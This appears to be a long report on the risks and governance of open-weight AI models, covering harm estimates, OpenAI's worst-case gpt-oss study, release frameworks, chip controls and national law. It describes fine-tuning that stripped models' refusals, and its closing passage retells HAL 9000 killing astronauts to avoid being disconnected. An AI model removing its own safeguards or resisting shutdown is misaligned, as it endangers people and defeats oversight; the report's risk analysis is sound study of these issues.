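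For rare disasters, the estimate depends mostly on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that one group a year attempts a biological attack, has a 0.1% chance of success without a model, and would cause $100 billion of harm if it succeeded. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same ratio applied to the whole attack, the expected added harm would be $42 million a year, with an interval from a reduction of $26 million to an increase of $162 million. If the group's initial chance of success were 1%, these figures would all be ten times as large. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding which assumption matters most than for estimating the total added harm.

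### Small steps and later changes

Developers usually compare a new model with the best models already available. If each new open-weight model raised an attacker's chance of success by 15% relative to the one before, tests would often be too imprecise to detect the increase, and an assessor who did detect it might reasonably call it small. After ten such releases, however, the chance of success would have quadrupled (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4).

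Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn of this effect in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study that OpenAI used in deciding to release gpt-oss. They recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so that a series of small increases doesn't add up to a dangerous level. One way to do this is to compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the best tools available on a particular date. The tenth release in the example would then count as a fourfold increase.

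An assessment on the day of release also misses what changes afterwards. GLM-5.2 needs a server, which seems to limit its misuse to people with money or expertise, but about two months later a gaming card could run another model with a similar overall score. Hardware with more memory also becomes available, and people can distil a large model into smaller ones. Better software can also add to the risk, as when ARTEX turned an existing DeepSeek model into a team of hacking agents without changing its weights.

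To allow for this, an assessor can repeat the calculation for later years. In the extortion example, suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 potential criminals can run the model in the first year, 3,000 in the second and all 10,000 in the third. The added harm is then $1.25 million, $3.75 million and $12.5 million. An assessment that covered only the first year would include 7% of the three-year total.

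Competition has the opposite effect, because a release adds harm only until an equivalent model would have appeared anyway. If another developer would have published one four months later, the release adds four months of harm. In the version of the example with $12.5 million of added harm a year, that is about $4.2 million. Every developer with close competitors can make this argument, and each may be right about its own model. But if all of them rely on it, they publish models that none of them would have published alone. An absolute limit avoids that problem only if most developers observe it, because once one developer exceeds it, the others' restraint does less good.

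### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Most developers that test open-weight models for misuse report how often the published version refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about modified versions. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking.

The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That budget is more than 200 times what Anthropic spent to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. In one round, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it did about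 as well as before on general science questions.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while reasoning. They also gave it specialist questions, as well as laboratory instructions in which it had to find mistakes inserted by OpenAI's o3 model. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

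Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, a closed model, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in textbooks, but lower on OpenAI's other tests. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in the comparison, but it did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

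The hacking results barely changed. The original model had not refused any of the tasks, so removing refusals did not help. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but so many failed attempts on a live system would risk attracting attention.

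Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without substantially advancing it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison was cautious in that the researchers did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how far gpt-oss was ahead. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss itself. Their training data was fairly small and included none of the previously unknown software flaws that real attackers look for. They used simple tools and did not try to restore filtered knowledge by training the model on large amounts of biology text. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for tasks the researchers could not test directly.

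The study also helps explain why filtering training data seemed to fail for gpt-oss when it had worked in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and included only about half the usual amount of several biology datasets. The resulting model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than removing nearly every relevant document, so the result doesn't show that thorough filtering fails on large models.

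### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before it finished the study. One was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and considered six urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight. In response to one, OpenAI trained the model on laboratory instructions with deliberate mistakes. In response to another, it reran all the models on a corrected version of a test that had overestimated their performance.

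METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, the recommendation that matters most for a release decision. OpenAI did not fully adopt it. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores but can't check whether a slightly higher one would have stopped the release.

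The review was narrow. OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

METR also points out that OpenAI's study left out the case where a biology company retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the improved weights, which other people could then misuse. Unlike the attacker in the study, those people would not need the skill to retrain the model themselves, and the company would not need to intend any harm.

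### Describing the attacker

A test result means little without a description of the attacker it applies to. A model that solves a task once in 100 attempts might help a patient group with a laboratory but be useless to someone who gives up after an evening. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker in a standard form before testing, using six attributes with four or five levels each.

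The last column of this table applies the form to the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Attacker in the gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Uses existing chat services | Makes breakthroughs in AI | Second-highest level: can change a model's weights |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Expert mastery | Able to collect specialist data |
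| Organisation | One person or a few people | Institution with 100 or more members | Not specified |
| Equipment and facilities | What anyone can obtain | Large, permanent facilities | Strong training infrastructure; no laboratory specified |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | At least $1 million for computing |
| Time | Less than a day | More than six months | Not specified |

The gaps affect how to read the results. OpenAI's attacker has plenty of computing power, but the study does not establish whether that attacker also has a laboratory or months to work in it. By contrast, someone who runs a downloaded model on a gaming PC needs only the second level of technical skill and money, and may own no special equipment beyond the graphics card.

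Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers as they stood in April 2026. Magic, an American company, described its hypothetical hacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other companies wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers, without defining the terms. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe the attacker at all. Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little on the subject, although they can do the least about misuse after release.

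A standard form would make it easier to compare tests from different companies. Two developers may both report that their models give "novices" little help, even though one tested people with no science education and the other tested biology students. Zhang's form would show this difference without requiring the developers to agree on which group matters more.

But the form describes one attacker at a time, and people with different abilities can help each other. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources similar to an AI company's. They consider the interaction between these groups more important than any single group, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified. For an open-weight model, the relevant profile may therefore combine the best modifier's technical skill with the downloader's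 money and equipment.

A profile also doesn't show how many such people exist or how likely they are to act, so those two terms of the expected-harm calculation remain guesses. Zhang doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable.

### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues wrote their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. It covers open-weight models whose potentially dangerous abilities approach those of the best closed models. Assessors consider four dimensions together:

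- The deployment environment is where and how people use the model, including what supervision exists.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, from a criminal to an accidental failure.
- The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can prevent the harm or recover from it.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what the society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable later, for example once all DNA suppliers screen their orders.

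The framework sets stricter triggers for open-weight models than for hosted ones because the developer can no longer apply filters or ban users. Anyone can run the model in any setting, so the first two dimensions are worse from the start. The third is also worse because Tse and colleagues want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, whereas developers can judge a hosted model with its safeguards in place.

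The result places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer has to restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can only warn others and help them strengthen their defences.

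The framework relies on an overall judgement rather than a formula for combining the four dimensions, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is also difficult to apply to a worldwide download. A country with good hospitals and well-maintained computers may withstand a release that does serious damage elsewhere, and the developer can't limit the file to that country.

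Another weakness is that the amount of testing depends partly on how a model compares with the best closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most thorough testing for open-weight models that exceed them, and lighter measures for those well below them. If closed models become dangerous enough, an open-weight model well below them could still do great harm. Tse and colleagues partly address this by setting absolute red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and other severe harms, and by asking developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases.

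### Delaying and withholding weights

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 was an early test of these ideas. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the German site KIberblick. Z.ai's description of the model said its hacking skills had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", closer to a finished attack.

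The delay gave defenders a head start. Axios reports that Z.ai offered to scan open-source programs for flaws and claimed its models had already found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is enough to fix a flaw in a well-maintained program, but many organisations take longer to install the fix.

Postponing the release did much less to make the model itself safe. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after the release, and Anthropic later removed the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues present the release as a good example of staged access, but they don't explain which zone the model was in. Under their definition, full publication requires the risk to be acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at building browser exploits as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations.

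Some developers withhold weights, as Alibaba has done with some of its larger Qwen models and Meta with Muse Spark. This prevents outsiders from modifying those models, whether the reasons for withholding them are commercial or related to safety. It has less effect on home users, who couldn't run such large models anyway. Alibaba still published Qwen3.8-27B, which is far more likely to end up on a private computer. A policy based only on model size would therefore miss some of the releases that matter most for consumer hardware.

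### Staged release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can release the model in stages, for example to its own testers first, then to selected researchers, and then to everyone through a hosted service.

The hosted stage works best if people can use the model much as they would at home. Casper and colleagues suggest letting users fine-tune it on the developer's servers without restricting their training data. A company would normally restrict this data for a model it intends to keep closed, but without restrictions, someone who wants a harmful version has little reason to disguise the data, and the developer can see what people try to make.

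A trial period without serious misuse provides only limited reassurance. If 10,000 people use the hosted version and none seriously misuses it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million people who later download the weights would include 300 who seriously misuse them. The real number could be higher, because people with harmful plans have a good reason to wait until they can run the model without being monitored.

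Developers can also limit downloads to approved users, but the restriction fails as soon as one of them shares the weights. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers in 2023, and the weights soon circulated publicly. Kapoor and colleagues cite that release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

Split deployment is one possible middle ground between hosting a model and releasing it for download. The user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user never has the complete model, so the developer can still cut off access. But the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. An attacker might also reconstruct the missing layers or train substitutes for them. Casper and colleagues report that researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold to prevent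 this.

Other methods would tie a model to particular secure chips, or encrypt it so that it works only with inputs the developer has processed. Requiring those chips would exclude most existing home computers. Current encryption systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion.

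## Restricting access through downloads, chips and law

Governments and companies can restrict an open-weight model at several points between the developer and the person who runs it, but they have the most power before the developer publishes the weights. After that, restrictions mainly affect companies and people who need a data centre, because anyone can copy a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

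A 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 17 GB, so it downloads in about 23 minutes at 100 megabits per second and fits on a cheap memory stick. At the same speed, GLM-5.3 would take more than eight hours and Kimi K3 about 31 hours, but a single 2 TB drive could hold both.

| Point in the chain | Restriction | Whom it mainly stops | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withholding the weights | Everyone, at first | Leaks, distillation, a rival's model |
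| Download site | Logins, approval, takedowns | Casual users | Other sites, file sharing, memory sticks |
| Server host | Customer checks, removing a model | People without a suitable machine | Hosts abroad, rented servers |
| Chip seller | Export licences | Companies that train or run models on a large scale | Smuggling, data centres abroad |
| User | Bans on use or possession | Companies and public bodies | Private use offline |

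### Licences and download sites

A licence sets conditions for using the weights. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Other licences prohibit specific harms. The original Stable Diffusion licence prohibited using the model to exploit or harm minors, but offenders used the model to make abuse imagery. To enforce such a condition, the developer has to find out who broke it and sue them.

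Licences work mainly on companies, which have lawyers and risk losses if they break the terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the European Union from using its image-reading models, although the files would run equally well there.

Hugging Face lets developers require visitors to log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading a model. This gives the developer a list of who downloaded the file, but not of anyone they pass it to. After its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright complaints to sites that helped people download it. GitHub removed a tool for downloading the model, but the weights kept circulating. The legal basis for these complaints is also uncertain, because copyright protects human authorship and weights come from an automated calculation.

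Popular models are even harder to remove. The National Law Review reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and that about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face are based on them. Hugging Face would have to find and remove all these modified versions as well as the originals. Alibaba runs its own download site, ModelScope, in China, where an American court order would have little effect.

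A takedown can still deter people who won't look for the file elsewhere. Takedowns are most useful for files with no lawful purpose, such as add-ons trained on images of a known abuse victim, because removing them doesn't inconvenience lawful users.

### Companies that host models

The largest open-weight models usually run on rented servers, so hosting companies can restrict them more effectively than download sites can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls on AI, argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

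Governments could also pressure hosts to drop certain models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a US proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Under such a rule, Amazon would probably stop offering Z.ai's models to its cloud customers. Those customers could still use Z.ai's own service, or rent a server and load the weights themselves. Renting the 16 processors needed for Kimi K3 would cost about $32 an hour, at the roughly $2 per processor-hour that Anthropic paid to modify GLM-5.3.

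Restrictions on hosts don't affect anyone running Qwen3.8-27B on their own gaming card.

### Why chip controls barely affect private copies

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. A common estimate of the number of operations is:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, which took an estimated total of about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A gaming card that managed 100 trillion useful operations per second would need about 2,500 years to do the same training, even if it had enough memory. The same card can generate text with a finished model of 27 billion weights faster than most people read. Chip controls can therefore slow down a developer that needs thousands of processors, but someone who needs only one can usually get it.

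The newest American rule shows the scale of computing that regulators are targeting. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Barik's *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy* gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

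The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, based on Nvidia's specifications, so it would take about 1,800 of these gaming cards to reach the limit. The 16 H200 processors that can run Kimi K3 have a combined TPP of about 250,000, or 2% of the limit. The rule could slow the training of the next Kimi model, but a small group could run the current one and stay far below the limit.

Earlier export rules covered the fastest gaming cards. In October 2023, the United States set a limit of 4,800 TPP for chips sold to China, and the RTX 4090 exceeded it with about 5,300. Nvidia then made a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with about 4,700. The new card calculated more slowly but had the same 24 GB of memory and memory bandwidth, so a model running on it could generate text for a single user almost as fast. In 2025, Nvidia also sold a version of the RTX 5090 in China with 24 GB of memory instead of 32,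 which is still enough to hold a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

Chip makers could also try to limit what their cards do. In 2021, Nvidia sold gaming cards designed to slow down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The company accidentally removed the limit from one model with a test driver, and by 2022 outside programmers had found a way around it on others. Slowing down only language models would be harder, because games use similar calculations to sharpen their images.

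Chip controls may still affect home users indirectly, by reducing the number of strong models that developers can publish or distil. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, argues that controls on chips, networking equipment and advanced memory delay China's training of frontier models and raise its costs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and designs, which also let the models run on more devices. Both can be right, because a chip shortage can delay the newest models while better methods let a gaming card run models about as capable as last year's.

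Distillation also weakens chip controls, because training a model on a stronger model's outputs takes much less computing than training from scratch. Companies with closed models are trying to prevent this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a way to extract Claude's reasoning. If such measures work, both the open-weight lag and the home lag will grow.

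### What compute thresholds miss

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need the most attention. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. California's AI safety law, SB 53, and China's draft export rules use 10²⁶. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, and small companies and universities fall far below these thresholds.

Models that fit on gaming cards usually fall below the thresholds too. By the formula above, a model with 27 billion weights would reach the EU threshold only after training on about 62 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-72B. It would need about 620 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

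Distillation adds almost nothing to the total computing used to train a model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil its R1 model into Qwen2.5-32B. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 0.02% of Qwen2.5-32B's original training. The EU's calculation includes the computing used to generate such examples, but the Act does not mention the computing used to train the larger model. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a model above the threshold while staying well below it.

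Mixture-of-experts models create a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that training compute makes them look weaker than they are because it reflects only their active weights. According to the newsletter, the largest training runs for Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so no Chinese model released by 20 October, including Kimi K3, had reached 10²⁶.

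A capability test avoids these problems, but no one can run it until the model is built. Regulators could combine the two, using compute to identify large projects early and tests to find smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

### The United States

American export rules generally don't cover technology that is public. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule extended them to the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

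Chinese open-weight models became a major political issue in July 2026, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. The White House's technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. On 21 July, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers.

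*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list restricts what American companies can export to a listed company. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but wouldn't in itself prohibit Americans from downloading its models. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. CTB with Zhou Zhou expects Washington to rely on bans on government purchases, technical defences and support for American open-weight models.

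The US testing programme also largely leaves these models out. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. Officials told American companies on 4 August that it would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, describe the exemption as covering open models in general. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check which account was right.

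Despite the exemption, the government can test an open-weight model by downloading the weights like anyone else. Its testing centre, CAISI, assessed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. But a test after a model's publication can only warn people, and only if officials are willing to publish the results. In June, the White House had told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while it implemented Trump's order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

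### China

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, whose government could stop its companies from publishing them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China without being traced.

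On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would prohibit the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It would also require a licence to export the weights and core technology of the most advanced general models. According to ChinaTalk, a model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

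- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or training efficiency.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule that applies only if the model was also trained on "important data". This is a Chinese legal term for information that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked.

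Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and meets the size condition. Qwen3.8-27B has about 1.4% of the required number of parameters. Of the three conditions, only the ranking condition is likely to cover a small model, for example by ranking in the top ten for training efficiency. The draft doesn't name the rankings that count, so officials would have a lot of discretion.

China's draft export controls would not cover technology that is already public, and they promise simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences. A company could therefore continue to publish weights if the government approved. The draft would also exclude access through apps and programming interfaces, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal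 that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, although it isn't doing so now.

ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, so officials may learn of some releases in advance.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and the rules were still a draft two days later. Developers had become more cautious by then. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot AI did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft may have contributed to these decisions, but Alibaba had kept some large models closed before. Fine-tuning may also undo the reductions in hacking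 ability.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to developers anywhere that offer a general-purpose model in the EU. They normally have to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, developers must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. A licence that excludes certain users, as Meta's did for Llama 3.2, would not qualify.

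The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add others because of their abilities or reach. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect them from theft. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU threshold but below the Chinese and Californian thresholds.

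Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, that would remove the developer's download page but not the copies that people have already downloaded.

Under the EU AI Act, someone who modifies a model can become legally responsible for the result, but in its 2025 guidelines the European Commission generally expects this only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute. The Act exempts purely personal use, so it affects home users mainly by influencing which models developers offer them.

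### Whether a ban could work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right points, such as large purchases of advanced chips. Because these purchases involve few sellers and a physical product, they are easier to control than individual downloads, which involve many people and leave customs officers nothing to inspect.

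The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 began with an unpublished Commerce Department letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use the model. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that it is unsettled what counts as an export when the weights stay in the United States and only the model's answers go abroad. Publishing the weights is more clearly a transfer of technology.

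Just Security objects that export controls on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. Such controls would also do little about misuse inside the exporting country.

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The answer depends on what the ban prohibits. An American ban on publishing weights would be fairly easy to enforce against Meta or OpenAI, but it would not bind Alibaba. A ban on offering Chinese models would bind American cloud providers and download sites. Most businesses would obey a ban on using those models. Enforcing a ban on possession against private individuals would require searching their computers, which brings the problems of device scanning.

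Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers also ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The Fable 5 suspension gave other governments a reason to prefer models they can run themselves. The National Law Review reports that President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Countries that share this worry are unlikely to join an American ban, and websites there could keep offering the files.

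In the United States, a ban might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections.

The closest precedent is encryption software, which the US government treated as a controlled export in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. First Amendment protection is harder to argue for model weights. Programmers write and read source code to exchange ideas, whereas an automated process produces weights, and nobody can read billions of them.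 Still, researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work.

If courts treated weights as speech, a licensing system would need safeguards. For film licensing, the US Supreme Court has required quick decisions and prompt court review, with the burden of proof on the government. A system that let an agency delay a release indefinitely without giving reasons would be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

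### The July 2026 dispute

On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter urging the US government not to impose broad restrictions on open-weight models (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). More than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined soon afterwards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, but Anthropic did not sign.

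The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that a ban would make matters worse, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need models of similar ability that they can adapt and run on their own systems. Closed models, in their view, can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and if a whole economy depends on a few of them, a single failure or theft affects everyone. With open weights, many independent teams can look for flaws. The signatories also argue that open weights save money, because a hospital or small company can adapt an existing model without paying for the most advanced one for every task.

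Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a piece published by Anthropic that his company had never advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that prohibiting American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest concern is that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority with a model it trained in secret, which a ban on open weights would do nothing to prevent.

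Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He accepts that the tests would have to be worldwide to be effective and thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing biological weapons. But he doesn't explain what should happen if an open-weight model fails. A company can add filters to a hosted model and test it again, but if the developer of an open-weight model can't make it safe enough, enforcing the test would amount to a ban on publishing it.

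The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to rules that favour closed models. It argues that the greater danger now is government control over how people develop AI and which tools they can use. It predicts that if Washington restricts American open-weight models, users at home and abroad will turn to foreign ones, and the United States will lose business and influence over the technology. Cato cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case in which an open-weight model helped the defenders. It wrongly names Claude as the attacker instead of OpenAI's agents, but this doesn't affect its argument.

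The best argument for limits on release is that they can be lifted later. If a developer holds back a harmless model, people lose its benefits for a few months until the developer publishes it, but nobody can reverse the release of a dangerous one. Even a temporary limit can give defenders a head start, as with GLM-5.3. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models itself, accepts this reasoning in its framework with Concordia AI.

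Both sides have commercial interests, though these don't settle who is right. Many signatories sell chips, servers or software for running open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Despite their dispute, both sides oppose a general ban and want legal action against illegitimate distillation.

They disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The answer probably differs between hacking and biology, because defenders can repair software faster than they can vaccinate a population. Amodei wants tests to decide such questions. Pre-release tests can measure what a model lets an attacker do, but not how quickly hospitals will install software updates.

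The effect of one country's restrictions on what people can download depends partly on which foreign models are available. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. That supports Cato's view that users would turn to foreign alternatives if the United States restricted its own developers. But the argument relies on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. If Beijing stopped them, US restrictions would have a much greater effect because fewer equivalent models would be available.

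The July dispute was also mainly about the most capable models. Amodei would exempt less capable ones from testing, and most models that fit on a gaming graphics card would probably be exempt today. Such models have been matching frontier results within about a year, so a fixed capability threshold would eventually apply to them too. A threshold that rose with the frontier might never apply to them, even if they became able to do things that had once justified restricting a hosted model.

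## How popular images of AI shape expectations about control

In films, an artificial intelligence is usually a single character that acts on its own, and the plot is about whether anyone can stop it. A local model is a file with many copies, and it does nothing until a person or another program runs it. Someone who expects the film version may look for an off switch that doesn't exist, or worry about the machine and overlook its user. Surveys show that many people imagine AI as a robot or a rival to humans, but it is much harder to establish that films or pictures gave them the idea.

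### One machine in one place

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. When HAL appears to have wrongly reported a fault, two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them outside the ship and cuts off life support for the crew members in hibernation. The surviving astronaut gets back in through an emergency airlock, enters HAL's core and pulls out its modules one by one until it stops working.

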